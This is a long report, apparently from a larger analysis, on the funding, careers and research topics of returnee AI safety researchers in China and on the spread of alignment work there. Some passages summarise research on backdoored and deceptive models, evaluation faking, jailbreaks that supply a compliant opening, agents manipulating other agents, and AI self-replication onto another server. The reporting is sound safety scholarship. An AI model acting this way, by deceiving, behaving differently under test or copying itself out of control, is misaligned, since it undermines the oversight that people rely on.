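Access to computing can also come with limits on the choice of topic. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which runs its own research program outside the universities, advertised a very large computing cluster to people graduating in 2025 and 2026. But *上海人工智能实验室2026届全球校招开启* describes a system in which the laboratory sets the problems and researchers take on its major projects. This would suit a safety researcher whose interests matched the laboratory's. The national grant provides far less computing but lets its holder choose the topic.

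### An illustration: what 4 million yuan buys

The budget below shows how an alignment researcher might spend 4 million yuan over three years, half from a national grant and half from a university match. The prices are assumed round numbers, and actual costs will differ by city and university. The budget excludes the researcher's own salary, which the university pays separately.

| Item | Assumed cost | Three-year total |
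|---|---|---|
| Four doctoral students | 50,000 yuan each per year | 600,000 yuan |
| One postdoc | 400,000 yuan per year | 1,200,000 yuan |
| Travel, data and paid human raters | About 67,000 yuan per year | 200,000 yuan |
| Computing | The remainder | 2,000,000 yuan |

In this example, people and travel use up the entire national grant, and the university's match pays for all the computing. If the match never came, the group would have five researchers and no money to run experiments, unless the university gave them time on its own machines.

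If an AI accelerator, the specialized chip used to train models, costs 20 yuan an hour to rent, 2 million yuan buys 100,000 hours, or fewer than four accelerators running continuously for three years. The group would do better to rent many accelerators for short periods.

Researchers can use a standard approximation to estimate how much training those hours allow. Training a model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. If an accelerator sustains 400 trillion operations a second, fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a little over three hours on one accelerator. Reinforcement learning takes more computation because the model must first generate the text it learns from, which adds about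 2 × N operations per token.

| Experiment | Accelerator hours | Cost at 20 yuan an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 3.3 | 67 yuan |
| Fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 29 | 580 yuan |
| Train a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens | 420 | 8,300 yuan |
| Reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model, with 10 billion generated tokens | At least 1,700 | At least 33,000 yuan |
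| Train an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | 500,000 | 10 million yuan |

The budget therefore covers most experiments that begin with a model someone else has trained. The group could give models a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to deceive in certain situations, and test whether different auditing methods find it. Fine-tuning 200 such versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, three times each, would take 17,500 hours and cost 350,000 yuan. The group could also study how models work internally, or test whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

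The same money cannot pay for training a competitive model from scratch. A researcher testing whether different pretraining data would make a model safer would have to use small models, and the results might not hold for large ones. Very large models are awkward even to run. One with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory, while a server with eight 80-gigabyte accelerators has 640 gigabytes.

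These estimates are optimistic because real projects include failed runs and generating text usually uses the hardware inefficiently. If computing cost 40 yuan an hour, the budget would buy only 50,000 hours. Hiring a second postdoc would cost as much as 60,000 hours at the original price, while a Pujiang grant for a separate project would add 15,000 hours.

### Comparison with an American startup package

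American computer science departments also usually negotiate startup packages privately, so there is no reliable standard figure to compare with the Chinese budget of 4 million yuan, or about $570,000 at seven yuan to the dollar. The same amount would also cover different expenses in the United States, where professors often have to pay for their students' tuition and health insurance as well as their stipends.

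If a doctoral student in the United States costs a professor $90,000 a year, four students for three years would cost $1.08 million. That is nearly twice the entire Chinese budget, which includes about $86,000 for the same number of students over the same period. China's cost advantage is much smaller for computing, because rental prices differ less between countries than student costs do. A Chinese package should therefore go furthest in research that needs many people and modest computing, such as examining a model's internal workings or running studies with human participants.

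Some scientists who have worked in China rate its support well above what they could get elsewhere. Jason Chapman, an expert on insect migration, is on a long-term secondment to Nanjing Agricultural University. He told Teng (2026), in *Overseas scholars drawn to China's scientific clout, funding*, that he would not have gone 15 years ago, but that funding, resources and support over the past five years had changed his mind. An unnamed materials scientist who had moved from Europe said a young professor building a research program had good reason to go. Neither works in AI, and people who accepted a post are more likely to think well of it.

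### Delays, reviews and the next title

A candidate usually signs with the host before knowing how much the national grant will pay. If the host matches the grant one-for-one, its contribution could be 1 million yuan or 3 million, or nothing if the application fails and the offer makes no separate provision. Published terms can also be provisional. SUSTech and CUHK-Shenzhen both advertised an April 15 cut-off for overseas experience in 2026, but the National Natural Science Foundation of China later set it at June 15. SUSTech had warned that its conditions came from the 2025 rules.

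Local governments often delay payments deliberately. A professor in Shenzhen claims the tax refund in the first three months of the following year and must still be working in the city then, so someone who resigned in December would lose the whole year's refund. Longgang spread its payments over five years, so recipients who left early presumably lost the rest. CUHK-Shenzhen warns candidates that government subsidies depend on the latest policy, so the city can change the rules between the offer and the payment. A subsidy that the university guarantees from its own budget is safer than one it only promises to help candidates apply for.

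The three-year length of the national grant also causes problems for student projects. A doctoral student who starts in the professor's first year and takes four years to graduate will still be studying when the grant ends. A student who starts in the third year will do nearly all their research after that. The illustrated budget leaves nothing to support either student once the grant ends, so the professor must begin applying for new grants well before the first students finish their main work.

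A tenure-track contract adds its own deadline, and tenured researchers may still face a review every six years, as at Tongji. New groups tend to start slowly, as the titleholders in *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China* did, so a third-year review could come too early to show what a group can do. It could also push an alignment researcher toward quick papers on new chatbot attacks instead of a long study of whether people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

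Some universities assess faculty in ways that can reduce this pressure. CUHK-Shenzhen promises to have international peers judge faculty on their academic contribution and influence, without numerical targets. SUSTech also uses international reviewers, and its tenure-line professors run their own groups. However, it is organizing larger teams around national strategic needs, which could make support for a safety project depend more on whether the government cares about the subject.

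Winning one talent title also makes the next one more important. Cities have set personal bonuses by title, and people who already hold one get priority for the systems science posts in Shanghai. A professor who has built a group of five needs another large grant to keep it after the startup money runs out. The national awards that pay enough are also titles, with age limits and reviewers who look closely at recent results. If a university offers a generous first package but no continuing budget, the group's survival depends on those reviewers' decisions.

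## Returnees who lead AI safety groups, how they were hired and what they work on

Faculty pages, homepages and publication lists document the careers of five researchers who trained or worked abroad and now lead groups in or near AI safety at Chinese universities. Two, both at Tsinghua, had published on language model safety before they moved. The other three brought skills from neighboring fields: reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), robustness against attacks, and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally). None of their profiles lists a Chinese national talent title.

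| Researcher | Doctorate | Last post abroad | In China since | Post in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaodong Yang | University College London | Assistant professor, King's College London | 2023 or earlier | Assistant professor, Peking University |
| Tianxing He | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Postdoc, University of Washington | September 2024 | Assistant professor, Tsinghua University |
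| Kaifeng Lyu | Princeton, 2024 | Postdoc, University of California, Berkeley | 2025 or earlier | Assistant professor, Tsinghua University |
| Xingjun Ma | University of Melbourne | Lecturer, Deakin University | 2025 or earlier | Associate professor, Fudan University |
| Quanshi Zhang | University of Tokyo, 2014 | Postdoc, University of California, Los Angeles | January 2019 or earlier | Associate professor, Shanghai Jiao Tong University |

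Five people are too few for percentages, and the sample is hand-picked. It is biased toward people who are easy to find, since all five work at famous universities, publish in English and describe their work as AI safety or something close to it. A returnee who tried alignment research, failed to get funding and went back to computer vision would be missing from the sample.

The stricter publication count by Xie and colleagues, which includes only researchers whose first paper lists a US address, would probably miss all five. Yang and Ma trained in Britain and Australia, Zhang earned his doctorate in Japan, and Tianxing He and Lyu both published as students in China before leaving for the United States.

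### What the record shows about hiring

Only one government talent scheme appears in the five profiles, the UK's Exceptional Talent Scheme, a visa route for leading researchers. The Home Office selected Yang for it before he returned to China, according to Peking University's page *Yaodong Yang*. Yang also holds the university's own title of "Boya" assistant professor. He and Zhang have both won "rising star" awards from Chinese branches of the Association for Computing Machinery, which are professional prizes that don't require winners to take a job in China.

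Zhang probably received national research funding within a few years of arriving. He works at a center named after John Hopcroft, an American Turing Award winner. Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2025) reports that 24 of the 25 faculty members who had joined the center by August 2021 had won NSFC funding. The NSFC gives many ordinary grants to people who never went abroad, so this figure does not show whether Zhang came through a talent program.

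Some AI researchers outside safety publish their talent-program titles. Xiamen University's *Shan Hongming* (2025), a short biography of an AI researcher at Fudan, lists a national program for young overseas talent, a Shanghai program for overseas talent and the NSFC's overseas grant. However, a researcher whose profile lists no title may still have one.

Lyu received his doctorate in 2024 and was teaching at Tsinghua by fall 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Kaifeng Lyu*. So he could not have completed the 36 months of work abroad that the Overseas Young Scientists Fund normally requires. If he won the grant, it must have been under the fund's exception for outstanding results.

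Academic rank is not very informative either. Zhang went straight from a postdoc to a tenure-track associate professorship, while Yang, already an assistant professor in London, took the same rank in Beijing.

None of the five has published a startup package, but parts of their support are visible. By 2026 Lyu had one master's student and five doctoral students, one of whom had joined from another group that year. The size of his group compares well with the four doctoral places over three years that Dalian University of Technology advertised to candidates for the national grant.

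Tianxing He gets extra staff through his second jobs. *Tianxing He* lists his part-time positions at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Xiongan AI Institute and advertises posts at both. The Shanghai institute hires recent graduates as full-time researchers, and both have openings for game developers. A university's doctoral student quota wouldn't cover these hires.

Yang's outside roles give him access to large models. He is chief scientist for language-model safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), according to the Berggruen Institute's profile *Yaodong Yang*. He has also led alignment work on three large models, including a Chinese company's Baichuan2 and a 33-billion-parameter model from Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. A normal startup package is too small to pay for training models like these.

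Two of the five have kept a formal tie abroad. Peking University's profile lists Yang as a visiting assistant professor at King's College London, and Ma is an honorary fellow at Melbourne. The three who came from the United States list no continuing American post. US scrutiny of dual appointments could explain that, but all three were also postdocs, who seldom have a position they can keep after leaving.

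### Research topics before and after the move

| Researcher | Before | After | Route into safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaifeng Lyu | Theory of deep learning; why alignment fails | Mostly theory of training; some safety | Had published on alignment |
| Tianxing He | Text generation, watermarks, detection of machine-written text | Simulated societies, games, attacks on models | Had published on misuse and bad outputs |
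| Yaodong Yang | Reinforcement learning, game theory | Alignment of language models | Turned to alignment from reinforcement learning |
| Xingjun Ma | Probably attacks on image models | Attacks on large models; safety alignment | Extended work on robustness |
| Quanshi Zhang | Interpretable vision models | Mathematical explanations of neural networks | Stayed with interpretability |

Everyone in the table had some technical connection to safety before taking it up. The clearest example of someone who came to the field late is Zhou Bowen, one of the senior returnees, a former IBM researcher who now runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

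### Yaodong Yang: from games to alignment

Peking University's profile of Yang describes his field as "game intelligence", meaning how software agents make decisions when other agents are doing the same. It mentions a 2022 award and lists reinforcement learning, game theory and multi-agent systems, but doesn't mention alignment. By December 2023 he was leading the university's Alignment and Interaction Lab and working on value alignment, according to SCAI's *Yaodong YANG* (2023), a biography for a conference in Singapore. University profiles go out of date, so the change may have begun earlier, but it became visible in the year after ChatGPT appeared, when Yang was either already in Beijing or about to move there.

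Yang's training in reinforcement learning suited the change, because developers commonly use it to align chatbots. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to earn a high reward. But a single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict, as when a detailed answer to a question about making poison is both helpful and dangerous.

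Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center* lists an algorithm called Safe RLHF among the achievements of Yang's team. Raters judge helpfulness and harm separately, and the team trains two models on their judgments. One gives each answer y to a request x a reward R(x, y) for helpfulness, and the other gives it a cost C(x, y) for harm. The chatbot then trains on a constrained problem:

maximize the average of R(x, y), while keeping the average of C(x, y) at or below a limit d

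The algorithm does this by maximizing R − λC and adjusting the weight λ during training. λ rises when the chatbot's answers exceed the limit on harm and falls when they are below it. Suppose the poison recipe has a reward of 5 and a cost of 3, while a polite refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With λ at 0.5, the recipe scores 3.5 and the refusal 1.5, so training favors the recipe. With λ at 2, the recipe scores −1 and the refusal 3, so training favors the refusal.

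Engineers use the same mathematics to train a robot to move as fast as possible without exceeding a set rate of collisions. Yang's group applied this method to language models, replacing the collision count with a cost model trained on human judgments of harm. Collisions are easy to detect, but the cost model can misjudge what is harmful, which makes the constraint less reliable.

Yang also continues to use game theory. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus* (Guoxi Zhang, Jiawei Chen and colleagues, including Yang, 2026) starts from the finding that language models tend to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. It models the search for values that several cultures could accept as a negotiation between players.

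Other work from the group has less to do with his earlier specialty. Kaile Wang and colleagues found that when an aligned model is trained further, its performance falls quickly and the model then reverts toward what it learned in its original training. They call this effect elasticity. It was stronger in larger models and in models with more original training data. If this holds for the largest systems, alignment could become easier to undo as models grow.

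*The State of AI Safety in China* lists Yang's lab among its 11 leading groups and highlights his work on "weak-to-strong correction", in which a small model corrects a larger one's answers. In 8 of the 11 groups, at least one senior author of safety papers had a best-paper award or nomination, or ranked among the most-cited 2 percent of scientists in their field. Like Yang, most of these researchers probably made their names in other work before moving into safety, because citations take years to accumulate and very few people worked on the safety of large models before 2023.

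### Kaifeng Lyu: an agenda formed at Princeton

Lyu is the best example of a returnee who brought alignment research back to China. In *Kaifeng Lyu 吕凯风*, he asks whether a systematic method, comparable to cryptography, could solve a large class of AI safety problems once and for all. He also lists several safety papers he wrote with colleagues at Princeton and elsewhere in the United States.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* was one of three papers to win an outstanding paper award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The paper compares these probabilities in an aligned model and the base model it was trained from. They differ mainly in the first few tokens of an answer, where the aligned model starts to refuse a dangerous request, and are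 much alike after that.

This makes the refusal fragile. If an attacker can get a model past its opening words, for example by supplying the start of a compliant answer, the rest may follow much as it would from the base model. Lyu's group found that alignment changes only the start of an answer, and Wang's team in Beijing reached the related conclusion that further training easily reverses alignment.

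Lyu also worked on keeping a model aligned when a company trains it further for its own purposes. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, he and his coauthors found that leaving the standard safety instruction out during this extra training, then putting it back when people use the model, reduces the loss of alignment.

These papers grew out of Lyu's theoretical work on why gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, tends to settle on certain solutions when many others fit the data equally well. One of his papers argues that this tendency leaves networks open to attack. In his safety research, he similarly studies what alignment training really changes and where it leaves the model exposed.

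Lyu's Tsinghua group has so far published more on training than on safety. By early 2026, he had written several papers with his current doctoral students on learning rates, repeated training data and a popular optimization method, but none on alignment. A returnee can thus have a real safety agenda and still lead a group that mostly works on other topics. The balance could change, since new students often start on their supervisor's best-developed topic and two of his five had only just begun.

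### Tianxing He: misuse, games and simulation

Tianxing He was studying bad model behavior several years before ChatGPT. A 2019 paper with James Glass, who supervised Tianxing He at MIT, examined whether someone could trick a dialogue model into producing offensive replies. A 2020 follow-up used examples of bad replies to train models not to give them. Still, most of Tianxing He's doctoral work was about generating text, according to the Tsinghua faculty page.

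Safety-related work made up a larger share of the research in the three years before the move. One project, SemStamp, improved watermarks, the hidden statistical patterns that let a program recognize machine-written text. Earlier watermarks depended on the choice of individual tokens, so rewording a passage could erase them. SemStamp divides the possible meanings of a sentence into regions and lets the model write only sentences that fall in approved ones. A paraphrase has roughly the same meaning as the original, so it usually falls in the same region and keeps the watermark. Other papers tested detectors of machine-written text and ways to prevent the company running a model from seeing what a user generates.

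The faculty page, written around the time of the move, announced plans to work on simulation, gaming and safety. The newer homepage lists eight projects that the earlier page did not, and they follow that plan quite closely:

- Four concern simulation or role-play, including a model city with households and a central bank, and 100 simulated people responding to vaccine policy.
- Two are attacks. One hides a harmful request in coded form across text and an image, and the other has an agent in a team of AI agents manipulate the rest to gain credit or avoid work.
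- One tests language models on cryptography, with 135 multiple-choice questions, 150 hacking challenges and 18 proofs.
- One tests whether models can write programs that find errors in other people's code.

Only the two attacks are clearly safety research, though the cryptography test is also relevant to misuse. The image attack studies the same question as the 2019 paper, with a far more capable target. Safety was one of Tianxing He's research interests before the move to Beijing, but the group now publishes more papers on the others.

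Returnees may influence students more than their papers show. Tianxing He also runs a monthly AI safety lunch at Tsinghua, where two students present their work. It is held in Chinese, and people from elsewhere in Beijing can apply to join. Such a meeting costs very little and doesn't need a national grant.

### Xingjun Ma and Quanshi Zhang: older skills, larger models

Ma works on attacks on AI models and defenses against them. The homepage *mind and universe in Atlantean language* lists adversarial attacks, which alter inputs to fool a model, first among Ma's interests, followed by backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding doctored examples to the training data. The model then behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger, such as a small sticker in a photograph. The page lists safety alignment of large models separately, under generative AI.

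Ma probably arrived at Fudan with expertise in attacks on image classifiers, since these were an established subject well before chatbots, though the homepage does not date these interests. The University of Melbourne page *Dr Daniel Ma* lists the 2026 paper *BackdoorVLM*, which sets up a standard test of backdoor attacks and defenses for models that handle both images and text. The basic threat is the same as for an image classifier, but the damage can be greater because a triggered chatbot could give a user dangerous instructions rather than just a wrong label. According to another 2026 paper, weak defenses can help an attacker build a stronger attack.

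Ma also teaches these methods in Chinese, through a graduate course on trustworthy machine learning and a coauthored textbook on data and model security. Both fall between the two meanings of *anquan*, safety and security, and could prepare a student for either field.

Zhang has changed topic the least. He was a postdoc in Los Angeles under Song-Chun Zhu, who moved to China in 2020, about two years after Zhang. Zhang's best-known paper from that period, *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), modified image-recognition networks so that individual units would respond to recognizable parts of an object, such as an animal's head. By January 2019, when he spoke at a Chinese computer-vision seminar, he was leading a group on explainable AI in Shanghai, according to VALSE's *20190116-03 可解释性AI专题* (2019).

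His later work has the same aim but a different method. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a 2024 paper that explains networks through "game-theoretic interactions". The idea is to treat pieces of the input, such as words, as players in a game, and to measure what they contribute together beyond what each contributes alone. For two words, with v as the model's output when it sees only the words in question:

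interaction = v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither)

Suppose a model that rates film reviews gives "good" a score of 2, "not" a score of −0.5, "not good" a score of −2 and a blank text 0. The interaction is −2 − 2 + 0.5 + 0 = −3.5. This large negative value shows that the model has learned to treat the two words as a unit. Each added word doubles the number of combinations, so an exact calculation is impractical for a long text.

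Whether this work counts as AI safety depends on the definition. An inspector would need to understand a model's internals to tell whether it was hiding its intentions, and Zhang's methods could help with that. But the approach came from computer vision, and Concordia AI leaves most work of this kind out of its count of safety papers.

### Senior returnees who built institutions

Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zhou Bowen had established careers before they returned to China, and they have contributed to AI safety mainly by creating or running organizations where other people do the research.

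Yao, a theoretical computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner, left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004, four years before Thousand Talents began. He founded the institute that employs both Lyu and Tianxing He. Lyu had been an undergraduate in its elite program, the Yao Class, and kept writing papers with Tsinghua researchers while at Princeton. The institute has a famous returnee at its head, a trusted undergraduate program and former students all over American universities, so it can recruit in ways that a government notice can't. Both of the returnees with earlier papers on language-model safety joined the institute, although with two people that could be chance.

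Yao also has political influence. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) names him among the leading figures of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British and American government AI safety institutes. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. When it launched in 2025, it mainly represented China abroad and did not test models itself, so its effect on university research is indirect.

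Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He started a series of international safety dialogues with Yao and two Western scientists, according to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). His institute has produced some alignment research. Concordia AI cites a paper arguing that an AI agent has to fit its user's intentions, its environment's behavior, and its own limits of time and money all at once.

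Zhou spent over a decade at IBM in the United States and then led AI at the online retailer JD.com before taking over the Shanghai AI Laboratory. He has said he began thinking about artificial general intelligence in 2016, but he started speaking publicly about safety much later, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. The essay credits him with supporting one of the largest and best clusters of safety research in China. One of the laboratory's tests, SALAD-Bench, includes more than 200 questions on topics such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation.

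Zhou's own best-known idea is the "AI-45° Law". On a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, he argues, progress should follow a 45-degree line, so that neither gets ahead. The paper behind it sorts safety methods into three layers, loosely based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causal reasoning:

1. Approximate alignment, which includes ordinary training on examples of good behavior.
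2. Intervention, which lets people inspect a system and correct it.
3. Reflection, in which a system examines its own actions and improves its grasp of human values.

According to the essay, some of the sorting is arbitrary. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is in the first layer and training on human feedback is in the second, although both adjust the model in similar ways. A more basic problem with the 45-degree line is that nobody has a common unit for safety and capability, so the angle depends on how the axes are drawn. A laboratory could satisfy the rule by choosing convenient scales.

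This framework has no obvious technical link to Zhou's years at IBM or JD.com. He probably brought back experience of running a large research organization. That experience may matter more to the field than any single method, since a director who cares about safety can assign dozens of people to it, though a new director could also reassign them.

### Comparison with researchers trained in China

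Yinpeng Dong took both his degrees at Tsinghua, finishing his doctorate in 2022, and stayed there as a postdoc until he became an assistant professor in February 2025. Tsinghua University's page *Yinpeng DONG* lists the safety and alignment of large models among his interests and describes his work on efficient ways to attack deep-learning systems. Much like Ma, he moved from attacks on older models to the safety of large ones, but he did so without leaving Beijing.

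This kind of research did not require foreign training. Papers on adversarial attacks were public and the models were cheap to run, so a student at Tsinghua could keep up with one in Melbourne. Time abroad seems to have mattered more for Lyu, whose alignment papers came out of work with a particular group of collaborators at Princeton.

Dong became an assistant professor about three years after his doctorate, and Lyu within about a year. That fits the complaint that Chinese universities favor candidates from abroad, but Lyu also had a major award, and the two work in different parts of the university. Dong could never have applied for the Overseas Young Scientists Fund, however good his work was.

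Fudan's best-known safety experiment also came from a group other than Ma's. In 2024 a team there set up language models as agents and reported that the models could make working copies of themselves without human help. Everyone on the team worked at Fudan, but the affiliations listed on the paper don't show where they trained.

Older scientists are harder to classify as trained in China or abroad. Zhang Bo helped found Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978 and spent two years at the University of Illinois as part of that effort. He warned about unreliable neural networks before ChatGPT was released, and said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. In 2015, Huang Tiejun of Peking University wrote about machines surpassing the human brain. In 2021, he and six coauthors published a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence,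 including the risk that it would escape human control.

The essay on Chinese scientists' views describes parts of the 2021 paper as confused. The paper proposes evolutionary algorithms as a way to give machines human values, then calls the same approach extremely difficult a paragraph later. But it came out at least a year before alignment appeared in Yang's public biographies, so worry about losing control of AI did not depend on the returnees. Technical methods were scarcer, and BAAI, which Huang chairs, had produced little safety research of its own. It chose Yang as its chief scientist for language-model safety.

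## Other ways alignment research reached Chinese universities, 2023 to 2026

The timing of the growth in alignment research in China suggests that returnees were not the main cause, although some, such as Kaifeng Lyu, had published alignment papers before they arrived. Chinese researchers could also learn the subject from open papers, foreign coauthors and international meetings, and regulators and companies gave them reasons to take it up.

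### Growth in Chinese safety papers

Concordia AI's first dataset covers papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024. Each had to study large models or AI for science and have a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, output averaged six papers a month for the first seven months and nearly 15 a month for the next six, or about 130 in all. Alignment was the most common subject.

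Concordia released a new edition of its report on July 14, 2026, along with a companion website (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*). The host of The Cognitive Revolution drew on both for an episode about a visit to China that month, and said the database showed 50 to 60 papers a month in mid-2026. The host put the 2023 figure at a couple a month, which conflicts with Concordia's earlier average of six. Output may have been lower in early 2023, before the first dataset begins, or the host may have been speaking loosely. Output grew eight to ten times in three years if it started at six papers a month, or 25 to 30 times if it started at two. The lower growth estimate is safer because it starts from a figure Concordia published for a stated period.

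Monthly output grew fastest at the beginning. It rose about 2.5 times between the two halves of the first dataset, then took more than two years to rise another 3.7 times. The two documented returnees who had published on language-model safety before moving both arrived after the early surge. Tianxing He reached Tsinghua in September 2024 and Lyu later.

Their groups are also too small to explain the later increase. If each of the five returnees profiled above produced one safety paper a month, a generous estimate for Lyu's group, together they would account for about a tenth of the total. Other returnees must have contributed, though nobody has counted them, but it would take dozens of equally productive groups to account for most of the total.

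Concordia's 2024 list of 11 leading groups includes two each at Tsinghua, Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and one at Fudan. It also includes the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Microsoft Research Asia and ByteDance's Responsible AI team. The ByteDance researchers who did the relevant work were in the United States, so some of the safety research counted as Chinese did not require anyone to return to China.

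### Open papers and similar experiments

Chinese scientists were learning about alignment from books and papers before ChatGPT. The 2021 article by Huang Tiejun and his coauthors on the dangers of artificial general intelligence based its survey of possible solutions on *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. It also cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere.

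By 2024 Chinese groups were modifying Western methods. Microsoft Research Asia and a Chinese institute built on Constitutional AI, a technique from the American company Anthropic in which a model judges and revises its answers according to written principles. They added a library of safety guidelines and combined the relevant ones with each request. Anthropic had published the basic method, so researchers could attempt this without having worked there.

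The Cognitive Revolution found close Western counterparts for nearly every recent Chinese safety paper it discussed. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) examines whether models behave differently when they recognize a test, a problem Anthropic has also studied. A model that refuses dangerous requests only when it suspects a test will score as safer than it is. *DeceptionBench* (2025) tests models for deception in realistic situations, a specialty of Apollo Research in London. The opening paragraph of *R²AI* (2025), whose senior author is Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites a Western program for AI with mathematical safety guarantees.

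Interpretability research has also become more common since 2024, when Concordia found little of it on large models. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, a March 2026 paper, begins with the worry that a model may comply on the surface while its internal representations remain unaligned. Western alignment researchers have discussed it for years.

In July 2026, at an event around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the podcast's host saw a Chinese presentation on isolating hazardous abilities in a "mixture of experts". Such a model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. If developers can confine knowledge of, say, making pathogens to certain experts, they can switch those off before releasing the model. AE Studio, an American company, published a closely related method with Anthropic the same month. The similarity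 doesn't prove that one group copied the other. The Chinese team may have arrived at the idea independently or started from an earlier paper on the technique, which had been public since October 2024. The host could not find a published version of the Chinese work, so its references can't be checked.

Open Chinese models have also helped research outside China. Palisade Research, an American group, used a Chinese model with downloadable weights to show that an AI system could break into another server and install a copy of itself. Chinese researchers were among the early contributors to work on self-replication. Fudan's paper on the subject appeared in December 2024, and another Chinese team had tried to quantify the risk by late 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

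Chinese institutions are starting to share their own tools too. In May 2026 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released FlagSafe with Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other partners (Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026)). The platform collects projects on attacking models, defending them and examining their internals, so students at any of these universities can now start from Chinese code.

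### Foreign coauthors

Researchers who work on a paper together can learn what the published version leaves out, such as which experiments failed and why. Concordia's 2024 report mentions an international team, including a Shanghai Jiao Tong professor, that studied the risks of using language-model agents in science. Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in China, worked with the University of Science and Technology of China on preventing the misuse of AI in chemistry, which gave university researchers a foreign partner without anyone moving to another country.

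The best-known joint paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, is about policy. It appeared in *Science* in May 2024, and its authors included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Two other Tsinghua professors, Ya-Qin Zhang and the policy scholar Xue Lan, also signed it (Tsinghua University, *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》*, 2024). A warning from such prominent scientists could make alignment a more respectable topic for doctoral students, but it would not teach them how to do the research.

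### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023. More than 20 scientists and governance experts met for three days at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Some signed a call for coordinated global action on safety research and governance, according to Tsinghua University's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

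The second International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) took place in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024. Tsinghua University's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024) describes it as China's first high-level closed-door forum on AI safety. Participants recommended "red lines" that AI development should not cross. Participants at the Venice meeting that September called AI safety a global public good. The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with misalignment (IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*).

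The fifth IDAIS meeting, in London in April 2026, focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the declaration warned that people with little technical skill could gain some of a state's cyberattack abilities within a year. It also mentioned loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems as a later danger.

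The dialogues may have influenced which risks Chinese researchers chose to test. Fudan's self-replication paper came out nine months after the Beijing meeting and has "red line" in its title. But the phrase was already common, and Premier Li Qiang had used it at Davos in January 2024 for limits that AI must not cross. Before the first dialogue, Chinese groups were already publishing about six safety papers a month, so the meetings cannot have started the growth.

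The dialogues also depend partly on returnees, since Yao and Zhang had both come back from abroad and had the standing to bring Hinton or Bengio together with senior Chinese scientists. They spread concern and contacts more than technical methods.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

A similar group of people set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched at an official side event of the Paris AI summit on February 11, 2025. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, one of Tianxing He's part-time employers, organized the event with a Tsinghua institute (Tsinghua University's *China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025)).

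The association's Chinese name means "network", which describes it better. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* compares its structure to that of the Canadian and French safety institutes, which also bring existing organizations together. Members include Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body. Several members run their own tests on models. Singer and colleagues found that some of these tests cover risks that worry the Chinese government, such as answers that harm the country's image. Others check whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals, as Western evaluations do.

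Singer and colleagues trace the association to a few Chinese scientists who were already worried about AI in the late 2010s. International events such as Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit helped make the subject a legitimate policy concern in China. They see the association as evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. That is plausible for policy, since the association's leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue, who advises the State Council.

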